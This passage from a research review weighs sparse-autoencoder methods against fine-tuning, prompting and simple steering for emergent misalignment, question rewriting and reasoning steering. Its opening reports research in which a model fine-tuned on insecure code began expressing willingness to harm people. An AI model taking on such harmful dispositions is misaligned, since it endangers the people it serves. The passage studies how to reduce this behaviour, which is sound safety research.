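Casademunt and colleagues first tried CAFT on multiple-choice questions with a spurious cue. They then applied it to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to express a willingness to harm people when asked about other subjects. Casademunt and colleagues wanted CAFT to produce a model that learns to write the code but otherwise stays well behaved. Marks reports that models trained with CAFT were up to ten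 times less misaligned than models trained on the same data in the standard way. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) also put the reduction at about tenfold, and note that it comes from two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B.

Ordinary methods can also reduce emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein did this by stopping training earlier. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, saved copies during training, and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. Misalignment appeared in seven runs. In five of these, the last safe copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two it had learned 87% and 75%, and the average was 93%. With GPT-4o, where they had no access to the saved copies, they lowered the learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment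 and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They also cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who changed the training data and reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, although targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

Schreiber and Goldstein accept that CAFT offers a better trade-off between alignment and task performance than early stopping, but they did not run CAFT on their own models. They found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, while the two CAFT models have 32 billion and 24 billion. They also point out that CAFT requires SAEs and human interpretation for each new model. A developer could combine CAFT with early stopping.

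Emergent misalignment may not belong under Marks's exception. Schreiber and Goldstein chose when to stop by giving each copy 240 prompts and having another model score the replies, so the misalignment was visible in the outputs once someone asked about other subjects. Developers ran such a test in the published case, but CAFT has a clearer advantage when they can't, or when they don't know what unwanted behaviour to test for.

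### The strength of the rule and the question of cost

Marks presents his rule as a heuristic based on the record of ordinary training. His argument doesn't rule out that features could help on a task with good labels. The rule is also hard to refute, because by the best ordinary method he means the best one possible, including methods nobody has invented yet. A researcher who beats fine-tuning and prompting on a mathematics benchmark has beaten only the versions someone tried. The rule is more useful as a reason to require those comparisons than as a way to judge their results.

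His exception also needs testing. People sometimes conclude from his argument that features help only where data or labels fall short. SHIFT and CAFT show that features can help there, but a simple alternative did about as well as SHIFT, and there are ordinary alternatives to CAFT that work without an SAE.

One reply to Marks is that labels and fine-tuning may be possible in principle but cost too much. His X-ray example partly supports this. A hospital could break the link between location and disease by moving sick patients, so the obstacle is the trouble and expense. If expense counts as a structural obstacle there, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count for a small team that can't afford expert labels for its metaphors. The difference between data that developers can't get and data they would rather not pay for is a matter of degree.

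Another reply is that a fix that takes few resources can be worth having even if training would do better. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and a user can adjust its strength or switch it off at any time. Someone who needs a modest improvement today may reasonably prefer it to a training run. Whether steering takes few resources depends on the SAE. Marks and colleagues describe training SAEs as requiring substantial resources, but only once per model. If an SAE is already public and serves many tasks, the resources used per task can be small. If someone has to train one for a single benchmark, fine-tuning may well take fewer resources.

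The reply about cost is much weaker against prompting, which needs no SAE, no access to the weights and few or no labels. Someone who can't afford to fine-tune a model on mathematics can try the obvious alternative, a better prompt, so a method that uses features also has to improve on prompting.

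## Rewriting misread symbols and metaphors: did the features cause the gain?

Wang and colleagues used SAE features to decide which questions to rewrite. They report that four small language models scored 10 to 18 percentage points higher on competition mathematics and 2 to 5 points higher on metaphor detection than they did with the original questions. But GPT-4, a much stronger model, did the rewriting, and the experiment didn't test how much the scores would improve if GPT-4 rewrote questions without the features. The SAEs may therefore have contributed little or nothing to the gains.

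### Competition problems and metaphorical verbs

The mathematics problems came from MATH, a dataset of 12,500 competition problems in seven subjects, including algebra, geometry and number theory. Each problem has a worked solution.

In metaphor detection, a model decides whether a given word in a sentence is metaphorical or literal. The usual guide is the Metaphor Identification Procedure. As Zhang and Liu (2023) summarise it in *Adversarial Multi-task Learning for End-to-end Metaphor Detection*, a word is a metaphor if its meaning in context contrasts with a more basic meaning but people can understand it by comparison with that meaning. *MelBERT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Don't twist my words", where "twist" means to distort what someone meant. Its more basic meaning is to bend something out of shape.

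Wang and colleagues used two datasets in which each sentence has one target verb. MOH-X has 647 short sentences from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and 48.7% of its target verbs are metaphorical. TroFi has 3,737 longer sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* of 1987 to 1989, and 43.5% of its target verbs are metaphorical.

### From features to a new question

The four models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma and Phi-3, with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE for each model on activations from the block of neurons in a middle layer, usually layer 12 or 13. The training text was 12.3 billion tokens, mostly web pages, with 200 million tokens of mathematics. GPT-4 then labeled the features.

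These SAEs were small, with 8,192 features each, about 1% of them active at a time. The smallest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about a million features. A small SAE may have no separate feature for a less-than sign, even if the model represents the sign correctly. The label of the nearest available feature could then make it look as if the model had misread the sign when it hadn't.

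For mathematics, a program found the strongest features on each symbol and compared them with a prepared list of mathematical attributes. If the features didn't match the list, the program flagged the symbol as ambiguous. GPT-4 then explained the symbol and rewrote the whole question. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, checked that the new question was equivalent to the old one, and GPT-4 tried again if it wasn't. The small model then answered the new question.

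The metaphor procedure had no fixed rule. GPT-3.5 used the features active on the target word to predict whether the small model would misunderstand the word in that sentence. If it predicted a misunderstanding, GPT-4 added a note about the word's meaning without changing the sentence.

### The equation and the champagne

In the printed mathematics example, the task is to find x if |4x + 2| = 10 and x < 0. Phi-3 first assumed that x was a positive integer. It then dropped the absolute-value bars, solved 4x + 2 = 10 and answered 2.

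The labels offer an explanation for the first mistake. The strongest feature on the less-than sign was about punctuation, especially commas and hyphenated numbers, and the second was about personal experiences. Only the third mentioned special symbols and numerical values. GPT-4 rewrote the question with "the absolute value of" and "less than" in words. Phi-3 now considered both cases:

4x + 2 = 10, so x = 2

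4x + 2 = −10, so x = −3

It rejected 2 because x had to be negative, and correctly answered −3.

The labels explain the second mistake less well. The strongest feature on the absolute-value bars was about code, including mathematical functions, and the second was about mathematical expressions. Both labels mention mathematics, yet Phi-3 ignored the bars as it had ignored the less-than sign. A simpler possible explanation for the improvement is that Phi-3 follows words more reliably than notation. Anyone could have tried replacing the symbols with words without looking at a feature.

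In the metaphor example, the question is whether "flowed" is metaphorical in "The champagne flowed at the wedding". The strongest feature was about the movement of liquids, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of a literal reading. They match the second feature, about social gatherings and celebrations, to the intended meaning of abundance, but that label seems to describe the wedding better than it describes "flowed".

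Phi-3 first called the word literal. GPT-4 then added that "flowed" implies "a free and plentiful availability", and Phi-3 changed its answer to metaphorical.

This note nearly reveals the answer. The identification procedure requires a reader to work out what the word means in context and compare that with its basic meaning. GPT-4 did the first and harder step, and the meaning it supplied plainly isn't the movement of a liquid. GPT-4 had to understand the metaphor to write the note, so the higher scores may measure how well GPT-4 detects metaphors and how readily a smaller model follows its hints. Wang and colleagues don't report GPT-4's own score on the same sentences, which would be a useful comparison.

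The mathematics procedure could help in a similar way, although the printed example doesn't. Suppose GPT-4 had explained the absolute value bars by adding that 4x + 2 must be either 10 or −10. The new question would still be equivalent to the old one, so it could pass Gemini's check, but GPT-4 would have done the step that Phi-3 got wrong.

### The size of the gains

All four models improved on all three datasets:

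| Model | MATH, original → rewritten (%) | MOH-X, original → with notes | TroFi, original → with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 30.6 → 48.6 | 80.1 → 84.4 | 61.5 → 65.5 |
| Mistral | 28.3 → 41.2 | 78.5 → 83.6 | 60.8 → 63.1 |
| Gemma | 27.9 → 38.6 | 78.9 → 82.9 | 60.9 → 63.8 |
| Phi-3 | 22.9 → 33.2 | 76.4 → 80.7 | 59.3 → 62.5 |

The mathematics gains are too large to be sampling error. Wang and colleagues don't state how many problems they tested, but Llama's two total scores match the averages of its subject scores when each subject is weighted by its share of the standard 5,000-problem test set, which suggests they used that set. The standard error of a score near 30% is about 0.65 points with 5,000 problems and would be about 2 points with only 500. With 500 problems, even Phi-3's gain of 10.3 points would be more than three times the standard error of the difference.

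The paper's significance tests add little evidence that the features caused the gain. The p-values for Llama and Mistral match a paired t-test on just eight pairs of numbers, the seven subject scores and the total. The total is an average of the seven, so it isn't independent. A test across subjects can show that the gain is consistent, but not what caused it.

The metaphor gains are smaller, and one of the test sets, MOH-X, is also smaller, with 647 sentences. Llama's 4.3-point gain on it is a net 28 more correct answers. How convincing this is depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If 28 went from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If 130 went from wrong to right and 102 from right to wrong, the net gain would be the same, but chance could easily produce it. Wang and colleagues don't report these counts. Still, all eight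 metaphor scores went up, so the notes probably helped.

### The comparison with specialist systems

Wang and colleagues also claim that their method outperforms earlier approaches to metaphor detection. They list four specialist systems:

| System | MOH-X | TroFi |
|---|---|---|
| AdMul | 83.9 | 63.3 |
| RoPPT | 80.1 | 63.3 |
| MrBERT | 79.8 | 62.7 |
| MelBERT | 79.2 | 62.0 |

With notes, only Llama beats all four on both datasets. Gemma beats them all on TroFi but is behind AdMul on MOH-X. Mistral is just behind AdMul on both. Phi-3 is behind AdMul on MOH-X and beats only MelBERT on TroFi.

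Llama leads AdMul on MOH-X by only 0.5 points, or about three sentences, which is less than the standard error of each score (about 1.5 points). Its 2.2-point lead on TroFi is about twice the standard error of the difference, which is modest evidence of a real advantage.

The scores may not measure the same thing. Wang and colleagues describe them all as accuracy, but at least three of the specialists' pairs are F1 scores. Those pairs match the F1 columns in *Metaphor Detection with Effective Context Denoising* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which has the same first author and introduced RoPPT. The figures for AdMul, Zhang and Liu's system, are probably F1 too, since that is the usual measure for this task.

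Given TroFi's share of metaphors, RoPPT's precision of 54.2% and recall of 76.2% correspond to an accuracy of about 62%. In 1,000 such sentences, about 435 verbs would be metaphorical. RoPPT would find 332 of them and miss 103. It would also wrongly label about 280 literal verbs as metaphorical, for a total of 383 errors. If the language models' figures really are accuracies, the mix-up slightly understates how well they did against RoPPT on TroFi.

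If the figures are F1 scores, however, they are unimpressive. A program that ignored the sentences and called every verb in TroFi metaphorical would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 43.5%, which gives an F1 of 60.7. Phi-3 scored 59.3 without notes, just below that program, and 62.5 with them, just above it.

The specialist models in the table were also at a disadvantage. MelBERT, MrBERT and RoPPT learned from a different collection of texts, and their developers used MOH-X and TroFi only for testing. *FrameBERT* (2023) lists much higher F1 scores on TroFi: 72.9 for MrBERT, and 73.2 and 72.4 for two other systems. These scores are probably higher because these versions learned from TroFi's own sentences. If so, they support Marks's rule that ordinary training does better where labels exist. Someone who wanted the best TroFi score would train on TroFi, or at least try a linear probe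 on the small model's activations, which Wang and colleagues did not.

### Doubts about the TroFi labels

Wang and colleagues think some TroFi labels are wrong. For example, TroFi counts "drag" as a metaphor in a sentence about an aerodynamic shape that reduces drag, and "filled" as a metaphor in a sentence about skin filled with dark pigment. The features most active on these examples relate to the literal meanings, so they conclude that the labels don't match what ordinary people mean by metaphor.

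They may well be right about both words. "Drag" isn't a verb in that sentence, although TroFi is supposed to contain only target verbs. But the argument treats a literal feature as evidence that the model misread "flowed", and also as evidence that the model read "drag" and "filled" correctly and the dataset is wrong. The features look the same in both cases, so a person has to judge the sentence to tell them apart. Features could still be useful for helping people find labels worth checking, but that is different from improving the model's answers.

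Bad labels also make the TroFi gains harder to interpret. If a note leads a model to call a literal word metaphorical, the score rises whenever the dataset contains the same error.

### What rewriting does without features

Rewriting can raise scores without access to a model's internals. In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to rephrase and expand each question before answering it. Their motivating example was whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month, which GPT-4 sometimes took to mean a month with an even number of days. Over ten simple tasks, its average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 89.8%. Accuracy rose from 21.4% to 86.8% on joining the last letters of four names, but only from 84.1% to 85.5% on common-sense questions.

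Some of that gain may come from the extra writing, which gives the model more steps before it answers. A second experiment avoids this problem and more closely resembles the method in dispute. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, answered questions it had rephrased itself and the same questions rephrased by GPT-4. On the five tasks with reported scores for both, GPT-4's versions raised accuracy by 3.6 to 5.0 points. On two of these tasks the gain was only four or five questions out of 105, but accuracy rose on all five. A strong model can therefore help a weak one by rewriting its questions, although Deng and colleagues didn't test competition mathematics or metaphor detection.

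Newer evidence shows that rewriting doesn't always help. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on problems from mathematics, logic and programming, including part of MATH. A rewrite could break a problem into subgoals, recast it as a different kind of task or remove surface detail, but it could not add assumptions, drop conditions or include intermediate results that would require solving the problem.

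The researchers compared three ways of choosing what to rewrite among 1,064 new problems. Each way rewrote slightly under a fifth of them:

| Who or what chose the rewrites | Average change on the rewritten problems (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from the problem alone | −5.6 |
| Random choice | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o, with guidance on which rewrites suit which problem types | +11.0 |

The guidance came from results on a separate set of problems. The random and guided choices used the same mix of rewrites, so the difference in their results comes from matching the rewrite to the problem. Guided rewriting raised average accuracy over the whole set by only about 2 points because most problems were left unchanged.

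These results partly support Wang and colleagues, because they make it less likely that just any rewriting would have produced the same gain, and they show that a good way of choosing can matter a great deal. In mathematics, even guided rewriting added only 0.5 points over all the problems, far less than the 10 to 18 points in dispute. But Zhang and colleagues found a good way of choosing without an SAE, based on the type of problem, which GPT-4o could infer from the text.

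Average accuracy would rise by 27.6 points if someone could try every rewrite of a problem and keep whichever gave a correct answer. Nobody can do that without knowing the answers, so this figure is a ceiling and not the effect of a usable method. Llama 3.1 8B gained 31.2 points on the problems that the guided method rewrote. The results for GPT-4o's unguided choices are harder to trust. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 6.7 points over the whole set but by only 1.0 on the fifth of the problems that had changed, and both figures can't be right if the other answers stayed the same.

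Other work also suggests that rewording a problem doesn't automatically make it easier. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RePro* that several models lost accuracy on rewritten versions of MATH and GSM8K, two sets of school mathematics problems. They suspect that the models had partly memorised the originals. The comparison is loose because their rewrites could also change the numbers and conditions.

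Zhou and colleagues also found that 13% to 20% of the MATH problems rewritten by three earlier methods had incorrect reference answers, which is a reason to doubt that one language model can reliably check another's rewriting. But such errors would probably lower the score in Wang and colleagues' procedure, because they presumably marked each answer against the original solution. A model that correctly solved an accidentally altered question would then usually be marked wrong.

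Wang and colleagues list variables such as x and y among the ambiguous symbols, because people use them in so many fields. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) renamed the variables in advanced problems. Uninformative or misleading names lowered the models' scores by only a few points, while changing the mathematical content lowered them much more, for example by 12.9 points for OpenAI's o3. These models were much stronger than the four here, so smaller ones may still have trouble with symbols. But the result gives no reason to expect that ambiguous variables cause a large share of errors.

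### How often GPT-4 stepped in

Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection that GPT-4, rather than the features, caused the gain. They reply that GPT-4 rewrites text only when the features suggest a likely misreading, so its involvement is "both necessary and minimal". If it rewrote everything, they say, the method would merely pass the question to a stronger model. They also say that a smaller fine-tuned model or a set of rules could replace GPT-4.

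Wang and colleagues don't report how many questions the features flagged, so we don't know exactly how often GPT-4 rewrote one. For mathematics, the scores give a lower limit. If Llama answered every unflagged problem as before, a net gain of 18 points means that GPT-4 rewrote at least 18% of all problems. The share would be exactly 18% only if Llama had got every rewritten problem wrong before and right afterwards.

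A more realistic estimate is higher. If Llama's original accuracy on the flagged problems was the same as its overall 30.6%, then 69.4% of them had wrong answers. Let s be the share of problems flagged and r the share of their wrong answers that rewriting corrected, with no right answers spoiled:

0.694 × s × r = 0.18

If rewriting corrected every wrong answer, s would be 26%. If it corrected half of them, s would be 52%. If it corrected a quarter, s would be 104%, which is impossible. So GPT-4 probably rewrote a large share of the problems. That wouldn't be surprising, because nearly every competition problem contains an operator or a variable, and Wang and colleagues say these symbols are often ambiguous.

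Showing that the features picked the right questions requires a comparison with other ways of selecting questions, even if GPT-4 intervened rarely. A problem with many symbols has more chances of being flagged and may also be harder to read, so counting the symbols might work as well as using an SAE. For metaphors, GPT-3.5 made the decision after processing the word in its sentence. It may have identified the metaphor from the sentence and made little use of the features.

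### An experiment with five arms

A direct test would give the same small model the same problems under five conditions, or arms:

- No rewriting.
- Rewriting every problem.
- Rewriting problems chosen at random, as many as the features flag.
- Rewriting the same number of problems, chosen by a language model that sees only the text and predicts which ones the small model will misread.
- Rewriting the problems that the features flag.

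GPT-4 should get the same instructions in every arm and should not see the feature labels. Each problem then needs only one rewrite, and the small model answers the original and the rewrite once each. The arms differ only in which of the two answers they use for each problem, so differences in rewriting quality can't affect the comparison.

The table shows three possible results for 1,000 problems, of which the features flag 400. **All the numbers are invented.**

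| Arm (accuracy in %, invented) | If only rewriting matters | If a prompted model chooses just as well | If the features add something |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All 1,000 rewritten | 45 | 38 | 38 |
| 400 chosen at random | 36 | 33 | 33 |
| 400 chosen by a prompted model | 36 | 40 | 35 |
| 400 chosen by features | 36 | 40 | 40 |

In the first column, using the features to choose which problems to rewrite scores 6 points higher than rewriting none, which is the only comparison Wang and colleagues made. But choosing problems at random does just as well, and rewriting all of them does much better, so it would be sensible to rewrite every problem and leave out the SAE.

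In the second column, the choice of problems to rewrite matters. Rewriting the 400 flagged problems corrects a net 100 answers, while rewriting the other 600 makes a net 20 answers wrong. However, a prompted model chooses equally good ones. The features may correctly describe what the small model misreads, but a developer doesn't need them to get the gain.

Only the third column would support the claim that the features improved performance, because there the features beat the prompted model by 5 points with the same rewriting and the same number of problems. If exactly one of these two arms solved the problem in 120 of the 1,000 cases, the standard error of the difference would be √120 / 1,000, or about 1.1 points. A 5-point lead would then be convincing, but a 1-point lead would not.

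Two more runs would make the result easier to interpret. One would give GPT-4 the feature labels for the flagged symbols, since the labels might improve the rewriting even if they don't improve the choice of problems. In the other, the small model would do its own rewriting. *RM-PoT* (2025) similarly uses one model both to reword mathematics problems and to solve them, so the gain can't come from another model's knowledge.

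The metaphor test needs one more change, because GPT-4's notes could hint at the answer and so raise the score in every arm. The researchers could replace them with notes that give a verb's dictionary senses without indicating which one applies. For "flowed", the note would list both the movement of liquid and abundant supply, and Phi-3 would have to decide which sense fits the sentence about the champagne.

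## Steering towards reasoning, compared with prompts and simpler directions

Steering avoids the main problem with the rewriting experiments, because the model gets the original question and no text from a stronger model while it answers. GPT-4's help therefore can't explain a higher score. Researchers report gains from adding features to a model's activations while it solves mathematics problems, but a prompt, or a steering direction made without an SAE, often works about as well or better.

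### Choosing a feature

SAE features are not labeled by whether they help with reasoning, so researchers usually shortlist candidates by comparing how active each feature is on two kinds of text.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared prompts with and without chain of thought, the written intermediate steps that a model produces before its answer. One prompt contained only a question, and the other added eight problems solved step by step before it. Xie recorded the features that were most active on the last token of each prompt, just before the model starts to answer, and discarded those that were also common without the examples. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, this removed one of the top five, a feature for numerical data in structured formats. The other four had labels about car diagnostics, healthcare studies, scientific algorithms and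 legal justifications. The car feature was the most active, but steering with the algorithms feature worked better, so Xie used that one.

In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the contrast is between two ways of writing the same solution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a verbal and a symbolic version for each of 100 problems. For 5⁵ ÷ 5⁴ − 5³ + 5² · 5, the verbal version says to simplify the terms with the same base and then add and subtract, while the symbolic version does the arithmetic, 5 − 125 + 125 = 5. Each feature i then gets the score

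scoreᵢ = (1/N) Σₚ |aᵢ(verbalₚ) − aᵢ(symbolicₚ)|

where N is the number of problems and aᵢ is the feature's average strength over the tokens of a text. A feature for commas is about equally active in both versions, so its score is near zero. A high score shows that a feature is typical of one style of writing, which doesn't guarantee that adding it will help. With one of their SAEs, Li and colleagues found the top of this ranking too noisy to use, so there they took the absolute value after averaging instead of before.

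*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025) ranks features by ReasonScore, which measures how much more strongly a feature activates on words such as "wait" and "alternatively" than on the other tokens of a model's reasoning. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, object that a feature can respond strongly to a word without making the model use it. They instead estimate how much each feature raises the score of each token the model could output. To do this, they multiply the matrix U, which turns the model's final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, by the feature's decoder direction. They keep a feature if at least two of the ten tokens whose scores it raises most are keywords for a reasoning strategy. For example, the keywords for checking an answer in a different way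 include "another" and "approach".

This left 143 of 65,536 features in one model and 357 in another. The researchers steered with each of these, and GPT-4o judged whether the new text showed the strategy more clearly than the old. It did for 61% and 52% of the shortlisted features in the two models, compared with 33% and 27% when the researchers used ReasonScore to pick the same number of features. That is good evidence for choosing features by their effect on the output, but it doesn't establish whether the chosen features represent reasoning.

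### Setting the strength

Steering must be strong enough to change the model's output but not so strong that the model repeats itself. For each validation example, Fang and colleagues started at a strength of 15 and lowered it by one at a time until the repetition stopped, then used the average of the resulting strengths. Li and colleagues tried several strengths and found that accuracy rose and then fell as strength increased, with many meaningless answers at high strengths.

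When Xie applied a constant strength of 600 to Gemma-2-2B, the model wrote "Since Since Since". A strength of 200 kept some of the accuracy but was still worse than the method Xie settled on, in which the strength decays from token to token:

αₜ = α · (1 / (1 + ωt))ᵏ

Here t is the number of tokens the model has written so far, α is the initial strength, and ω and k control how quickly it falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 for the first token, 119 for the second, 50 for the third and about 3 for the ninth. Xie also rescales each steered activation to its original length. If the added vector is much longer than the activation, the rescaled result points almost entirely in the feature's direction. The method therefore steers the first few words very strongly and later ones only weakly, so it may do little more than choose how the answer begins, which anyone can do by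 typing the first word.

### Gains on mathematics benchmarks

Li and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. One of their four benchmarks was GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school word problems with worked solutions, including 1,319 in the test set. The others were MathOAI, the high-school mathematics test from MMLU, and the middle levels of MATH. The last row of the table shows a direction they made without an SAE.

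| Accuracy, original → steered (%) | GSM8K | MATH, levels 3 and 4 | MMLU, high-school mathematics | MathOAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, one feature | 60.3 → 62.7 | 21.5 → 21.5 | 24.8 → 27.0 | 30.2 → 32.8 |
| Gemma 2, one feature | 88.0 → 90.7 | 51.1 → 50.6 | 51.1 → 52.2 | 60.2 → 62.6 |
| Distilled Llama, one feature | 82.7 → 85.7 | 78.1 → 79.8 | 73.0 → 76.3 | 78.6 → 83.4 |
| Distilled Llama, no SAE | 82.7 → 85.7 | 78.1 → 82.8 | 73.0 → 78.1 | 78.6 → 83.0 |

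Ten of the 12 scores went up with feature steering, but the gains are small. On GSM8K the team used a random sample of 300 problems, so the three gains there are seven, eight and nine extra correct answers. They used this sample both to search for good features and strengths and to report their results. The largest gain, 4.8 points, is on MathOAI, which also supplied the 100 problems used to find the features.

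The direction in the last row is for models that have no SAE. For each of the 100 problems, Li and colleagues subtracted the average activation on the symbolic version (yₚ) from the average on the verbal version (xₚ). They then looked for directions u of length 1 that make the following sum large:

Σₚ (u · (xₚ − yₚ))²

Squaring keeps differences with opposite signs from cancelling. If two problems gave the differences (3, 0) and (−3, 0), their average would be zero, but this method would still return the direction (1, 0). The researchers tried the ten best directions. On the distilled Llama, this method tied with the SAE feature on GSM8K, beat it on two benchmarks and fell 0.4 points behind on the fourth, so the SAE wasn't necessary for the gain. Li and colleagues suggest that SAEs may add noise because they learn from so much unrelated text.

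Steering with the SAE-free direction beat two other methods on the distilled Llama. BoostStep retrieves similar worked steps while the model solves a problem, and MathNeuro amplifies neurons linked to mathematics. Both were weak baselines, since BoostStep scored below the unmodified model on three of the four benchmarks and MathNeuro did so on two.

Li and colleagues also found that steered answers were longer on every dataset, measured on the quarter of questions that had the shortest answers before steering. This comparison exaggerates the effect of steering, because answers picked for being unusually short will tend to be longer after almost any change. If the extra length is real, it alone may explain some of the gain, since a model that writes more steps has more chances to find an error.

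### Steering after a wrong answer

Fang and colleagues wanted control over how a model reasons, and tested it for five strategies, including backtracking and restating the problem. They used the same distilled Llama and Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba, with problems from AIME (a difficult American high-school competition) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Three language models voted on whether each continuation showed the intended strategy more than an unsteered one:

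| Method | AIME (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the scores of keywords directly | 41 | 49 |
| Inserting an instruction into the reasoning | 43 | 51 |
| Direction from contrasting examples, no SAE | 62 | 72 |
| SAE feature | 76 | 87 |

Here SAEs beat both prompting and a simpler direction. The features had an advantage, though, because Fang and colleagues tried every shortlisted feature on validation examples and kept the best, and they describe no such search for the other methods. The scores also measure only whether the text shows a strategy, so they don't show whether the answer is right.

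To test accuracy, the team collected answers the models had got wrong, added the word "wait" to make the model continue, and steered the continuation. They compared this with adding "wait" alone (a method called budget forcing) and with asking the model to reflect and answer again.

| Wrong answers corrected (%) | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, AIME 2025 | Llama, GPQA | Qwen3, MATH-500 | Qwen3, AIME 2025 | Qwen3, GPQA |
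|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to reflect | 14 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| "Wait" alone | 21 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 7 | 5 |
| "Wait" and direction without an SAE | 22 | 2 | 9 | 21 | 8 | 8 |
| "Wait" and SAE features | 33 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 14 | 12 |

Fang and colleagues describe the average lead over "wait" alone as an absolute accuracy improvement of 7%, but it covers only answers that were already wrong. The distilled Llama gave 495 wrong answers in eight attempts at each of the 500 MATH-500 problems. Correcting 33% of them instead of 21% fixes about 59 more answers, or 1.5% of all 4,000. In practice, a user doesn't know which answers are wrong, and steering might make some correct answers wrong.

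Some of the leads are also uncertain. On MATH-500, the lead over the direction without an SAE is convincing for Llama (33% against 22%), where each figure has a 95% interval of about 4 points either way, but not for Qwen3 (24% against 21%), where the intervals are 7 points.

The SAE method relied on training, whereas budget forcing has none of this kind. A small network, the router, took each piece of reasoning as input and selected one of 15 features. To train it, Fang and colleagues took 4,919 other problems with known answers, steered the wrong responses with candidate features, and generated eight continuations each time to see which features led to correct answers. Trying all 15 features on one wrong response takes 120 continuations. A fairer comparison would be with a router trained on the same continuations to select among written instructions, or among directions made without an SAE.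 By Marks's rule, a team with nearly 5,000 problems and their answers should also try fine-tuning.

### One feature against one word

Xie made the closest like-for-like comparison, in which the same model answers the same problems with one feature, a mean activation difference, or a word at the start of its answer. The mean activation difference comes from the prompts that Xie used to choose the feature:

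v = (1/K) Σᵢ (hᵢ with examples − hᵢ without examples)

Here hᵢ is the model's activation on question i, and K is the number of questions. Xie noticed that steering with v made Gemma-2-2B start its answers with "If" and Gemma-2-9B with "First", so Xie also tested those words without steering. The corresponding words for the two features were "Since" and "to".

Xie scored the answers in two ways. Raw accuracy takes the last number in the output as the answer. Filtered accuracy counts an output as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it. One question asks how many groups of five apples a person can buy with 60 dollars if each group costs 5 dollars. A model might correctly reply "12 5 apples", which would count as wrong under raw accuracy because the last number is 5.

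| GSM8K accuracy, raw / filtered (%) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 5.76 / 5.76 | 22.29 / 22.37 |
| With an instruction | 11.14 / 11.44 | 42.84 / 44.43 |
| Mean activation difference | 12.13 / 13.04 | 53.37 / 58.68 |
| Answer starts with "If" | 15.09 / 16.38 | |
| Answer starts with "First" | | 53.90 / 58.15 |
| Answer starts with "Since" | 16.38 / 18.43 | |
| Answer starts with "to" | | 48.67 / 51.55 |
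| One SAE feature | 16.83 / 18.88 | 49.13 / 52.16 |
| Eight solved examples in the prompt | 27.22 / 27.30 | 69.60 / 69.68 |

On the smaller model, the feature more than tripled the score for the question alone. Its filtered score corresponds to 249 correct answers out of 1,319, compared with 172 for the mean activation difference, a gap of about four standard errors. However, starting the answer with "If" also beat the mean activation difference, and starting it with "Since" gave 243 correct answers, six fewer than the feature. On the three other sets of word problems that Xie tested with this model, "Since" had a slightly higher filtered accuracy than the feature.

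On the larger model, the mean activation difference scored 6.5 points higher than the feature on GSM8K but lower on the other three sets. The biggest gap was on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 simple arithmetic problems, where the feature scored 70.8% and the mean activation difference scored 56.0%, which was below the 64.7% for the question alone. The feature scored higher than the word "to" on all four sets, by 2.5 points on SVAMP and by less than one point on the others. So a feature can steer better than a mean activation difference, but it was rarely much better than the right first word.

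The filter raises some methods' scores more than others, because an output that contains more numbers is more likely to include the right one by accident. On the larger model, it adds 5.3 points to the score for the mean activation difference, but less than 0.1 to the scores for the question alone and the prompt with eight examples. "First" narrowly beats the mean activation difference on that model in raw accuracy, but scores lower with the filter.

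The steered scores are probably too high as well. When Xie tested different decay rates, the best results were 52.16% on GSM8K with k = 3 and 70.80% on SVAMP with k = 4. These are the same as the final scores for Gemma-2-9B, which suggests that Xie chose the decay rate for each benchmark using the problems that produced the reported score. A typed word has no strength or decay rate to tune. All the results come from a single run, so they don't show how much the scores would change with other examples or another choice of feature.

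Every steering method scored well below the prompt with eight solved examples, which reached 27.3% on the smaller model and 69.7% on the larger one. Xie used those examples to find the feature, so anyone who can choose a feature this way already has a prompt that works better. Steering could still be useful where such a long prompt takes too much computation, although adding the word "Since" takes even less computation than steering.

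Steering did better against prompts on some tests of format. Xie steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to write entirely in capitals without being asked to. Steering with one feature worked 81.6% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a direct instruction and 65.5% for steering with the mean activation difference. For lowercase, the mean activation difference (95.6%) and the best feature (92.2%) both beat the instruction (80.0%). For JSON, a format for structured data, the mean activation difference worked 97.6% of the time, compared with 67.1% for adding the word "JSON" to the prompt and only 43.9% for the best feature.

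### Steering towards a concept

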